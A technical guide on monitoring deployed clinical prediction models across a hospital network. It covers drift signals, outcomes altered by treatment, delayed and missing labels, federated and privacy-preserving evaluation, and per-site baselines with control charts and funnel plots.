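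The title calls such a shift an "early indicator", but the evidence for that is thin. Fernández-Narro and colleagues analysed all 12 years together, after the fact, and the match depends on a single event that hospitals knew about in advance. The database also blurs admission dates by up to a year, so the study could not have shown which change came first. The Veterans Affairs study gives further reason for doubt. Nineteen of the model's inputs shifted noticeably, including telehealth use, but the model's performance drifted just as much when Kolla and colleagues rebuilt it without the inputs they suspected.

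Newer methods are designed to respond only to harmful changes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea that many slightly different models usually fit the training data about equally well. These variants mostly agree on patients similar to those in the training data and tend to disagree on patients for whom the data gave little guidance. The method repeatedly measures the largest disagreement between any variant and the deployed model on ordinary patients to learn the normal range. It then takes the same measurement on new patients and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high.

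Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts death within 14 days among hospital patients. From 2018 onwards the data changed but performance hardly fell, and the method raised few alarms. It did raise alarms when they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, for whom the model performed much worse. However, every rival method also caught that change, so the result from 2018 onwards is more informative. With only 50 patients from a heart disease dataset, the method caught a harmful change 69% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between runs. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the kind of change. If patients look the same to the model but their outcomes have changed, the variants will agree as much as before.

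For now, an early signal justifies checking performance but is poor evidence that it has fallen. Where labels are expensive, Kore and colleagues suggest that a hospital pay for a full evaluation only after such a signal shows that the data have changed.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Some labels are misleading even when they arrive on time, because staff have acted on the model's predictions and changed the outcomes. Suppose that 50 of a hospital's patients would be readmitted within 30 days under ordinary care. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%. Staff then arrange follow-up visits for everyone flagged and prevent half of the 40 readmissions. The records now contain 20 readmissions among flagged patients and 10 among the others. Sensitivity appears to be 67% and positive predictive value 20%,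 although the model is no worse. If staff later stopped the visits, both figures would return to their original values and the model would seem to have improved.

A hospital can check only patients who got no extra treatment, since their outcomes are unaltered. Because clinicians mostly treat patients with high scores, the untreated patients are not typical, and overall measures such as AUC will be wrong for the whole population. Feng and colleagues show that this approach can still work if the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk. For example, it can check whether the share of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% who went on to have the event has changed. That share doesn't depend on how many such patients there are. The approach also requires one of two conditions to hold.

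One assumption is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This is plausible if clinicians decide mainly on the basis of the score. If they also use other recorded facts, such as age, the hospital can compare patients who match on those facts too. The assumption fails if a nurse notices that someone looks ill, arranges treatment and never records the observation.

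The alternative is to assume that selection bias stays constant over time. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% have that risk without treatment, but clinicians spot and treat the sicker ones, so only 22% of the untreated patients have the event, which is 8 points too low. If the untreated rate later rises to 32% and the gap is still 8 points, the true risk has risen from 30% to 40%. The hospital doesn't need to know the size of the gap, because it cancels out when the hospital compares one period with another.

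That second condition can fail if clinicians begin to distrust the model and rely more on their own judgement. In a simulation where clinicians changed their behaviour just as the model began to decline, the change partly hid the decline and the chance of detecting it fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this timing unlikely because clinicians would have to notice the decline immediately. But clinicians may well notice within weeks, and detection took longer in the simulations when their behaviour changed earlier.

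If clinicians trust the model so much that they treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, hardly any untreated high-risk patients are left to check. In the simulations, this made little difference when the decline affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, but it greatly delayed detection when the decline was concentrated among high-risk patients.

Feng and colleagues also tried their method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using past records from the University of California, San Francisco. They counted patients as untreated if they had received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. One possible cause was a change in how the anaesthesia department gave these drugs. That could also have changed which patients counted as untreated, so the alarm alone does not prove that the model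 had got worse.

Ignoring how treatment changes outcomes makes detection times inconsistent. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a readmission model and compared several monitoring charts. The chart that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect a decline across the whole population, partly because treatment had already lowered the observed positive predictive value, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Of the charts that accounted for treatment, the best tested for overconfident risk estimates within subgroups rather than a fall in average predictive value.

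Hospitals can also keep some outcomes free of the model's influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, discusses hold-out groups, whose members receive standard care whatever the model predicts, but notes that these are hard to arrange for models that predict readmission or death. Withholding a warning that might save someone's life is difficult to justify. In the readmission simulations, randomising treatment sped up detection when the decline affected patients who received follow-up, but slowed it when the decline affected those who did not. A silent trial before launch, in which staff never see the model's predictions, is a less troubling way to collect outcomes the model hasn't influenced, but it can only supply a baseline.

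### Late and incomplete labels

If labels are merely slow, the main risk is counting them too early. Suppose a hospital has 280 alerts, of which 80 are correct, and the labels confirming those 80 arrive evenly over 90 days. After 30 days the hospital has confirmed about 27, so positive predictive value appears to be 10% when it will turn out to be 29%. Recent months would always seem to show a sharp drop in performance. The hospital can avoid this by giving every patient the same follow-up window and leaving patients out of the figures until their window has closed.

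A hospital can assess performance earlier by comparing months after the same amount of follow-up, for instance January's figures after 30 days with previous months' figures after 30 days. The labels that arrive first are a biased sample, though, because doctors often diagnose the sickest patients soonest. A faster laboratory would also make the model look better. For a six-month outcome, a hospital might also track deaths within 30 days, provided staff remember that the model was built to predict a different outcome.

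Labels may also arrive at different speeds across a network. Suppose five of the ten hospitals confirm outcomes within two weeks, while the other five take three months. If the coordinator adds up whatever has arrived, the labels for recent months will come mostly from the fast hospitals. If those hospitals have lower miss rates than the slow ones, the network will always seem to have improved recently, and the improvement will vanish as the slow hospitals report. The coordinator can reduce this problem by grouping labels by the month of the prediction rather than the month they arrived, reporting how many labels are outstanding, and comparing the fast hospitals only with their own past.

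Waiting for all ten hospitals to report would delay the use of results from the five fast ones. If the miss rate among kidney patients doubled everywhere, one month's misses at the five fast hospitals would rise by 3.5 standard deviations, and the coordinator would know two weeks after the month ended. Across all ten hospitals, the rise would be 5.0 standard deviations, but the coordinator would have to wait three months to see it. Checking both totals uses the fast hospitals' data twice, which the alarm rule has to allow for.

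Some labels never arrive. If doctors order the definitive test only for flagged patients, many missed cases stay undiscovered and sensitivity looks too high. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 patients who have a disease, and the hospital discovers only half of the 20 it missed. The hospital will calculate a miss rate of 10 in 90, or 11%, instead of 20%. If it then tests fewer unflagged patients, the calculated miss rate will fall even if the model has not improved.

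The hospital can correct this with an audit, in which experts establish whether a sample of unflagged patients had the condition. A purely random sample is inefficient, because only 20 of the 1,720 unflagged patients in a normal month have it. An audit of 100 would find about one, or about two after the miss rate had doubled. It is better to sample more heavily from patients who scored just below the threshold and weight the results accordingly. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, since a faulty data feed can give a very sick patient a score near zero. The sampling also has to change as the patient population does. Kore and colleagues warn that a sample designed for mostly male patients will give the wrong overall figure if most patients are later women.

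A small audit can be more informative if a second model predicts the missing labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, calculate the error rate from these predictions, then correct it by comparing predicted and true labels in the audited cases. For example, if the predictions imply an error rate of 15% among unaudited cases, and 12% among audited cases where the true rate is 18%, the corrected estimate is 15 + 6 = 21%. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise, but don't bias it.

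In a test on everyday images that became gradually noisier, Zhang and colleagues had one true label for every 15 unlabelled cases. The average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at around step 760, compared with 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test. Cutting the delay by about a fifth is worthwhile, but it doesn't replace collecting more labels. In a hospital, the patients whose outcomes are checked would also have to be a random sample, not just those whose results came back first.

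The following choices suit different kinds of delay.

| When labels arrive | Main measure | What to watch meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Within days | Miss rate and positive predictive value every month | Inputs, for faults in the feed |
| After one to three months | The same, for patients whose window has closed | Scores, alert rate, and recent months compared at equal age |
| After six months or more | The same, with calibration | Scores, and a related outcome with a shorter window |
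| Only for flagged patients | Positive predictive value, with an audit of unflagged patients for the miss rate | Alert rate, and how many unflagged patients doctors test |
| On time, but treatment may have changed them | Calibration among untreated patients, or a hold-out group | How often staff treat patients at each level of risk |

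## Computing performance without moving patient records

In federated evaluation, each hospital computes the model's performance from its own records and shares only summaries. Whichever measures the network chooses, the results have to be comparable across hospitals.

### From records to summaries

The hospitals first agree on a definition of a case that is precise enough for a program to apply. In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, all four health systems used the Sepsis-3 definition. A patient counted as a case if staff took a culture and started a course of antibiotics, which together indicate a suspected infection, and the patient's organ function worsened by at least two points on a standard scale around the same time. A program can check this from timestamps and laboratory results, which leaves little room for local judgement. But patients whose sepsis nobody treated don't count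 as cases, so they never appear among the model's misses.

Each hospital then translates its records into a common format. Consistent times matter as much as consistent names and units. Wong and colleagues ignored any score the model produced after a patient met the sepsis criteria. Suppose one hospital timestamps a culture when the doctor orders it, and another when the laboratory receives it. Sepsis will seem to begin later at the second hospital, and some late warnings will count as successes there.

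Next, every hospital runs the same program. In *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*, Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024) gave four British hospital groups a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that costs £45 to £85, with the software installed. The model screened emergency patients for COVID-19. Staff removed patients' identities before loading the records, and the program applied the rules on which patients to include. Three of the groups evaluated the model on 32,986 patients from the second wave of the pandemic and sent back only the results. The AUCs were 0.87, 0.88 and 0.92.

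The coordinator can't open the records behind a summary, so errors are easy to miss. Soltan and colleagues checked one group's evaluation by repeating it on the central server, which is possible only if that group may share its data at least once. If it may not, the coordinator can send every hospital the same file of invented patients and check whether the program returns the right answers. Some errors are visible in the monthly figures. A hospital can't miss more cases than it had, and a subgroup can't have more cases than its hospital. If the number of patients suddenly halves, the most likely cause is a failed data extraction.

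### Measures that add up exactly

Cormode and Markov (2022) point out in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* that if every hospital sends the counts behind its sensitivity and positive predictive value, the coordinator can add up the counts and calculate exactly the figures that pooled records would have given. Averaging the hospitals' percentages can give the wrong result. For example, if one hospital flags 100 patients, 50 of them correctly, and another flags 400, 40 correctly, their positive predictive values are 50% and 10%. These average 30%, but only 90 of the 500 flagged patients have the condition, so the pooled value is 18%.

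Calibration can also be checked by adding together totals from each hospital, if the hospitals use the same bands of predicted risk. For each band, a hospital sends the number of patients, the sum of their predicted risks and the number who had the outcome. Here is one band, for predicted risks between 10% and 20%.

| | Patients | Expected cases | Actual cases | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
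| Hospital A | 200 | 30 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 14 | 27 | 1.9 |
| Both | 300 | 44 | 60 | 1.4 |

The bottom row is exact, but it suggests a moderate problem at both hospitals when hospital B has a serious one. Federated evaluation gives the same figure as pooling the data, with the same faults, so the coordinator still needs each hospital's row.

Measures that depend on how patients are ranked can't be added up this way. Wong and colleagues found that the median time between the model's first warning and the onset of sepsis ranged from 1.9 hours at one of four health systems to 10.3 hours at another. The four medians aren't enough to calculate the median for all the patients together. The separate AUCs aren't enough to calculate an overall AUC either, because AUC compares pairs of patients, who may be at different hospitals.

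### Average AUC and pooled AUC

Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients, and half the patients at each have the condition (cases) and half do not (non-cases). At the first hospital, the model scores every case 0.4 and every non-case 0.2. At the second, it scores every case 0.9 and every non-case 0.6. The AUC is 1.0 at each hospital, so the average is also 1.0. Pooling the scores gives an AUC of 0.75, because a quarter of the pairs compare a case from the first hospital (0.4) with a non-case from the second (0.6), and the model ranks these pairs wrongly.

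The average AUC measures how well the model ranks patients within a hospital. This matters if each hospital sets its own threshold, since thresholds of 0.3 at the first hospital and 0.75 at the second would separate the patients perfectly. The pooled AUC measures how well the model ranks all the patients on a single list, which matters if the hospitals share a threshold or send patients to the same specialist unit. With a shared threshold of 0.5, the model would miss every case at the first hospital and flag everyone at the second.

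For detecting drift, the AUC within each hospital is usually more useful than the pooled AUC. In a network of ten equal hospitals, nine in ten of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC compare patients from different hospitals. The pooled AUC can therefore change because one hospital has grown, or because all the scores at one hospital have shifted upwards, even if the model ranks patients within each hospital as well as before. If a hospital has too few cases for a stable AUC, the network can add up the correctly ranked pairs within each hospital and divide by the total number of within-hospital pairs, which gives an exact result because both are counts.

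A pooled AUC requires a different method. Each hospital sorts its scores into the same bands and reports how many cases and non-cases fall into each. The coordinator adds up these histograms and calculates

AUC ≈ (pairs with the case in a higher band + half the pairs in the same band) ÷ all pairs.

The only uncertainty comes from pairs in the same band, because the histogram doesn't show which patient scored higher. Take one hospital in the imaginary network, with 100 cases and 1,900 non-cases. If the only bands are "flagged" and "not flagged", the upper band has 80 cases and 200 non-cases, and the lower one has 20 cases and 1,700 non-cases. Of the 190,000 pairs, the model certainly ranks 136,000 correctly, and 50,000 are in the same band. Counting half of the same-band pairs as correct gives an estimate of (136,000 + 25,000) ÷ 190,000 = 0.85, but the true value could be from 0.72 to 0.98.

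Adding bands narrows the range quickly. Cormode and Markov proved that with 50 bands, each holding the same number of patients, the error is at most 0.01 if cases and non-cases are about equally common. If the scores are spread smoothly, around 100 bands reduce the error to about 0.0001. The error doesn't depend on which hospital holds which patients, so the method is just as accurate when the hospitals differ greatly.

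In *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, Xu and Cormode (2025) extend the idea to the whole ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged, for every possible threshold. Their method uses the combined histograms to estimate about 100 quantiles of the scores, separately for cases and non-cases, and joins them with a smooth line. The area between the estimated and true curves was often close to 0.001. They note that the older practice of averaging the sites' curves doesn't reproduce the pooled curve when sites differ.

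### A sepsis model at four health systems

In a large federated evaluation, Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the American medical records company Epic Systems, on 227,091 hospital visits. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025. Each health system analysed its own visits from just after it had switched to the new version, and no patient data moved between them. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

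| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis cases | 1,345 | 2,326 | 1,880 | 1,850 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The thresholds may differ so much partly because each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before switching it on, which strictly speaking made it four related models. A pooled AUC would have mixed their different scales, as in the example of the two hospitals, so it made sense to report the sites separately.

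A higher AUC also did not guarantee more useful alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better on sepsis already present when patients arrive, which fits the bottom row of the table, and worse on the complicated patients at large referral hospitals. With four sites, they could not separate these explanations.

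The results were weaker over shorter periods. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each individual score predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case. The new version still beat the old one at every site. The old version, which kept running silently in the background, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. A network could likewise keep the old version running silently whenever a developer releases an update.

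One weakness is the definition of sepsis, which includes taking a culture and starting antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so the model could help create the cases it appears to predict. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch, which is reassuring, but all four hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. The study also gives one set of results per site rather than a series over time, so it could supply a baseline for monitoring but can't show whether the model's performance drifted.

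### Protecting the summaries

Summary statistics can still reveal information about individual patients. If a small hospital reports one case of sepsis among its kidney patients, someone who knows which kidney patient was on the ward can guess the diagnosis. Detailed ROC curves carry a similar risk. *DPAUC* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which someone who had part of a dataset and its exact ROC curve could reconstruct the rest. Networks have three common defences, and each makes drift harder to detect in a different way.

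Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn the sum of the hospitals' numbers but not the individual numbers. Suppose three hospitals missed 4, 2 and 3 kidney patients. Each pair of hospitals privately agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 57 for the first and second hospitals, 12 for the first and third, and 31 for the second and third, the coordinator receives

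4 + 57 + 12 = 73, 2 − 57 + 31 = −24, and 3 − 12 − 31 = −40.

Individually, these numbers are meaningless, but they add up to 9, the true total. Real protocols use far larger random numbers and can still work if a hospital drops out halfway.

The protocol gives an exact sum, so the coordinator loses nothing when it only needs a total, such as the number of misses among kidney patients across the network. But the total hides which hospital has a problem, and a decline at a single hospital can easily go unnoticed. The coordinator also can't spot a hospital that sends a wrong figure by mistake. A sensible compromise is for each hospital to monitor its own counts while the coordinator monitors the sums. The hospitals can also correct for changes in their shares of patients if each multiplies its sensitivity by its old share before the protocol adds the results.

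Secure aggregation doesn't protect the total. Cormode and Markov point out that anyone who knows the total and every number but one can find the last by subtraction. A coordinator that gets one total for all ten hospitals and another for nine of them can find the tenth hospital's number the same way.

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise. A parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one patient's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. For a single count, the usual noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1.

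That is a lot of noise when numbers are small. If the miss rate doubles among one hospital's kidney patients, there are 2 extra misses a month. The monthly count already has a standard deviation of 1.3 from chance, and the noise raises it to 1.9, so the rise shrinks from 1.6 standard deviations to 1.1. The hospital would need more than twice as many months of data to detect the rise with the same confidence.

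The network as a whole has 20 extra misses, a rise of 5.0 standard deviations before any noise is added. If each of the ten hospitals adds its own full amount of noise, the rise falls to 3.3 standard deviations. In distributed differential privacy, each hospital adds only a small share, and the shares add up to one full amount, so the rise is 4.7 standard deviations. But each hospital's figure then has too little noise to be safe on its own, so this works only with secure aggregation.

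In practice the hospital needs more noise than this, because one patient affects several figures. A missed kidney patient counts as a case and as a miss, in both the hospital's total and the subgroup, and so appears in four of the 12 numbers that the hospital sends each month. To keep ε at 1 overall, the hospital has to quadruple the noise on each number, to a standard deviation of 5.7. Even a decline among all of its patients would then stand out by only 2.9 standard deviations instead of 5.0. Late labels make this worse. Sun and colleagues note that the privacy loss from their method grows in proportion to the number of evaluations of the same data, so a hospital that reports on January's patients after 30, 60 and 90 days uses three times the allowance.

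The simplest defence is small-cell suppression, in which a hospital withholds any count below a minimum because small counts are the easiest to trace to a person. If the rule hides counts from 1 to 10, a hospital with 10 kidney patients a month could miss every one of them and the coordinator would still see a blank. Adding up the hospitals' counts doesn't help, because ten blanks could stand for any total from 10 to 100. The coordinator also shouldn't read a blank as zero, because a rise from 10 misses to 11 would then look like a jump from 0 to 11. Sometimes a hospital has to hide a larger count as well, so that nobody can recover the small one by subtracting from the total.

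Suppression does much less damage if hospitals apply it after adding up their counts. They can combine their kidney-patient counts through secure aggregation and apply the rule to the total, which is normally about 20. A single hospital can add up six months of its own counts before reporting, though that delays the alarm.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how detectable a doubling of the miss rate is after one month, with noise for a single count at ε = 1.

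| Protection | Kidney patients at one hospital | All patients at one hospital | Kidney patients at all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Secure aggregation | Not visible | Not visible | 5.0 |
| Each hospital adds noise | 1.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Secure aggregation with one dose of noise | Not visible | Not visible | 4.7 |
| Each hospital hides counts from 1 to 10 | Hidden | 5.0 | Hidden |

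For ten hospitals with a contract between them, monthly alarms are probably best based on exact totals for each hospital and securely aggregated totals for subgroups. Adding noise makes more sense for figures that the network publishes.

### How accurate private estimates are

Early research on private AUC used datasets far larger than most hospitals could supply. In 2022, Sun and colleagues tested a method on 458,407 records from online advertising. Each participant counted the model's correct and incorrect predictions at 100 thresholds, added noise to every count and sent the results to a server. With ε = 1 and ten participants, the estimates averaged 0.769, compared with a true AUC of 0.770, and typically varied by 0.002. When the researchers divided the same records among 1,000 participants, each adding its own noise, the average dropped to 0.746.

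The method fails on small datasets. Baykara, Ünal and Akgün (2024), in *FHAUC*, repeated the test with 15 participants and only 25 thresholds. On 10,000 records, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.24, too large for them to be useful. On 1,000 records they averaged about 70, though an AUC can't exceed 1. The errors are this large mainly because one patient can affect the counts at every threshold, so the privacy allowance must be divided among them all. With 100 thresholds and four counts at each, the noise on every count has a standard deviation of nearly 570.

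Histograms with fixed bands waste less of the allowance, since each patient falls into only one band. Cormode and Markov's 2022 experiments got good accuracy under noise with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 records. For the newer method of Xu and Cormode, the error due to noise is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases or non-cases, whichever is smaller. The imaginary network's 1,000 cases a month may well be enough for a private AUC, but the error would be about a hundred times larger for one hospital's subgroup with 10 cases.

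Calibration is difficult to estimate even without privacy noise, because each band contains few patients. Cormode and Markov showed that the error of their method shrinks only with the cube root of the number of people, so halving the error takes eight times as many people. Privacy noise adds little to this error, but only because chance variation is already so large.

Baykara and colleagues propose encryption instead of noise. Their server calculates the AUC from encrypted counts that it can't read, and the participants decrypt only the result. Even with 100 records, the result was within 0.004 of the true value. The calculation took 0.68 seconds for 100 participants. However, the method assumes that no participant colludes with the server, and a result without added noise offers no protection against subtraction. An AUC from 100 patients also varies a good deal by chance, even when it is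 calculated accurately.

### A monitoring service at two British sites

The British company Newton's Tree makes FAMOS, the Federated AI Monitoring Service. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, examined it in the pilot of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test products together. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the service tracks the quality of an AI product's input data, the product's outputs, and how often staff agree with them. A hospital can examine its own cases in detail. Manufacturers see only anonymised trends for their products across sites, and oversight bodies see combined trends for all products.

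None of these requires a confirmed diagnosis, so FAMOS collects early signals and not the miss rate or any other direct measure of performance.

The pilot took place at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, using software from two companies that reads chest X-rays. The published results are interim. Data reached the dashboard quickly, within 20 seconds at Leeds, according to Newton's Tree's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*. Glasgow's X-rays had twice as many artefacts (flaws in the image) as those from Leeds. Unusual images mostly resulted from jewellery, the patient's position or the angle of the X-ray. The Glasgow images also formed four distinct clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. If one of those hospitals began to send more patients, these lasting differences could easily be mistaken for drift.

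Over time, the four readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often, while the four in Leeds agreed with it about as often as before. The MHRA thinks this may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough thought. Newton's Tree states less cautiously that one site showed more of this bias. But all four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some worked at night, whereas three of the four Leeds readers had over ten years' experience and all four worked office hours. The MHRA acknowledges that a single reader could account for much of the trend. The Glasgow readers may also have been right to agree more often, for example if they had learned when to trust the software.

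The pilot could not settle this, because FAMOS doesn't check whether the AI or the reader is correct. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a March 2025 discussion among regulators, clinicians and industry. Participants stressed that the dashboard can't determine whether an error has occurred, and warned that changes affecting particular groups of patients could go unnoticed because it doesn't include demographic data. The pilot report's summary mentions detecting model drift, but the detailed results contain no case in which the AI became less accurate and FAMOS raised an alarm. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) doesn't fill this gap, because it covers seven other products.

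The pilot is good evidence that hospitals can share monitoring data quickly without sharing records, but it is not good evidence that FAMOS can detect a decline like the one in the imaginary network. It also did not establish how large a change should trigger an alarm. Workshop participants suggested investigating when results deviate from a standard by, for example, 5%, but the right figure depends on how much a hospital's results normally vary.

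## Setting each site's baseline and running a control chart

To judge whether this month's results are unusual, a hospital needs a baseline of earlier results or scores and a rule for how far a new result can differ from that baseline before someone investigates. Control charts provide the rule, but even a good chart gives misleading alarms if the baseline is wrong.

### Choosing the baseline

Using the network's average miss rate of 20% as every site's baseline would be simplest, but it would cause false alarms at hospital A, where the rate is 28%, and could hide a decline at hospital B, where it is 12%. Scores also differ between sites. Comparable thresholds in the Epic study ranged from 14 to 37, so ordinary scores at one health system would look like drift at another.

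A hospital can instead set its baseline from its own results, either from a local test before launch or from the first months of live use. Live data are easy to collect, but if the data feed was faulty from the first day, the fault becomes part of the baseline. A hospital with very few results could start with the network's baseline and shift towards its own as cases accumulate.

In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) compared these options in a simulation. Their model uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a patient's breast cancer. They treated four data sources as separate sites and altered some of the model's prediction scores to imitate drift. A monitor at each site tested whether each new batch of scores had the same distribution as the baseline. For comparison,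 a central monitor tested the scores from all four sites together. In the table, sensitivity is the share of drifted batches that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Baseline | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms in batches without drift | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central monitor | 0.551 | 0.912 | 7% | 0.671 |
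| Network baseline at each site | 0.901 | 0.632 | 35% | 0.723 |
| Each site's own baseline | 0.862 | 0.746 | 14% | 0.774 |
| First batch of live data | 0.657 | 0.756 | 20% | 0.685 |
| Blend that shifts towards the site | 0.818 | 0.713 | 21% | 0.743 |

Site baselines had the highest F1 score. They raised sensitivity from 0.551 with central monitoring to 0.862, but lowered precision from 0.912 to 0.746. Precision was also inflated for every method, because drift affected between a fifth and a half of each simulated series. If only one batch in 50 had drifted, about 11% of alarms would be correct with site baselines and 13% with central monitoring, assuming the same error rates.

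The results also varied widely between runs, and one of the four sources had only 11 reference cases, too few to describe a distribution of scores. The simulated drift was abrupt, so the study provides little evidence about gradual decline. The monitors tracked only scores, so the study can't show whether any of the changes would have made the predictions less accurate. The results do support using a site's own baseline if it has one, and a blend as a reasonable substitute if it doesn't.

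### Baselines that absorb a decline

A baseline that keeps updating can hide a gradual change. Suppose the miss rate at one hospital rises by one percentage point a month, from 20% to 40% over 20 months. If the baseline is the average of the previous six months, it is always 3.5 points behind. With 100 patients a month, the miss rate has a standard deviation of at least 4 points, so no month looks unusual even though the rate doubles. Against a fixed baseline of 20%, the difference reaches three standard deviations after a year.

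Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that research on concept drift usually compares each observation with the average of all observations so far, including the current one, whereas industrial quality control compares it with a target or an estimate from a preliminary period. They think an updating baseline should at least leave out the newest observation.

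Disease surveillance often leaves a longer gap. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes one version of the Early Aberration Reporting System that compares the current count of people with certain symptoms with the previous seven counts, and another that skips the latest two. A gap helps detect an outbreak that builds over several days, but it helps much less with slow drift. In the hospital example, skipping three months would widen the difference only from 3.5 points to 6.5.

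Another safeguard is to update the baseline only when nothing seems wrong. In the blend that Rafael-Palou and colleagues tested, the baseline is

λ × network distribution + (1 − λ) × site distribution,

where λ starts at 1 and shrinks as data arrive, but only after batches that raise no alarm. A slow decline can pass this check every time. (The paper adds a second condition, that the latest p-value be lower than the previous one. This seems to be the wrong way round, since a lower p-value means a worse match with the baseline.)

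Evidence from industrial sensors on whether updating the reference helps is mixed. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) compared a fixed reference, one refitted every hour, and a guarded version that limited the influence of extreme values. For one attack detector, the AUC was 0.848 with the fixed reference, 0.709 with the hourly one and 0.920 with the guarded one. For another detector, the guarded reference was still worse than the fixed one.

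A hospital is safer keeping its baseline fixed and changing it only by a deliberate decision. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) does this with chest X-rays. Once a change has settled and someone has audited it, staff can replace the old baseline with a newly validated one. The study did so in January 2021, after the start of the pandemic, using images from the previous three months. The hospital should keep the old baseline on file, because a series of small, sensible revisions can add up to a large decline.

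### Small sites

A baseline from few cases is unreliable even if it never moves. A hospital with 20 baseline cases could easily record a miss rate of 10% or 30% when the true rate is 20%. Shrinkage, also known as partial pooling, reduces this problem by pulling each hospital's rate towards the network's, most strongly where data are scarce:

baseline = w × hospital's rate + (1 − w) × network's rate, where w = n ÷ (n + k).

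Here n is the hospital's number of baseline cases, and k depends on how much hospitals' true miss rates differ. If those rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, k is 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05² = 64. A hospital that missed 8 of 20 cases gets a weight of 0.24, and its baseline is 25% instead of 40%. A hospital that missed 28% of 600 cases gets a weight of 0.90 and a baseline of 27%. The coordinator needs only the counts, so hospitals don't have to share records.

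*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this method that works with log odds and can adjust for each patient's risk. Shrinkage improves the estimates on average, but it can give a wrong baseline for a small hospital that really is unusual. If the model truly misses only 10% of patients there, a baseline estimated from 20 cases would be about 18%, and a later doubling of the miss rate to 20% would look normal. The hospital should therefore recalculate its baseline once it has more cases from a period it has checked.

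### Comparing hospitals of different sizes

To find a hospital where the model was poor from the start, the coordinator has to compare hospitals with each other. A ranking would be unfair because small hospitals have the most extreme results by chance. The statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended a better display in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004). Each hospital is a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its rate on the vertical axis. Limits around the network rate p narrow as the number of cases n grows:

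p ± 3.09 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

If the hospitals differ only by chance, about 99.8% of points fall between these limits. With a network miss rate of 20%, the upper limit is 37% for a hospital with 50 cases and 26% for one with 400. A rate of 30% is therefore unremarkable at the first hospital but a reason to investigate the second.

The formula assumes that every hospital has the same true rate. Real hospitals differ, so the limits are too narrow and flag too many of them, especially large ones. The usual correction widens the limits to allow for ordinary differences between hospitals. Pavlou and colleagues compared methods on data from 88 British hospitals that performed procedures to open blocked heart arteries. The methods that allowed for such differences identified seven outliers in total but agreed on only two. The uncorrected limits flagged several more.

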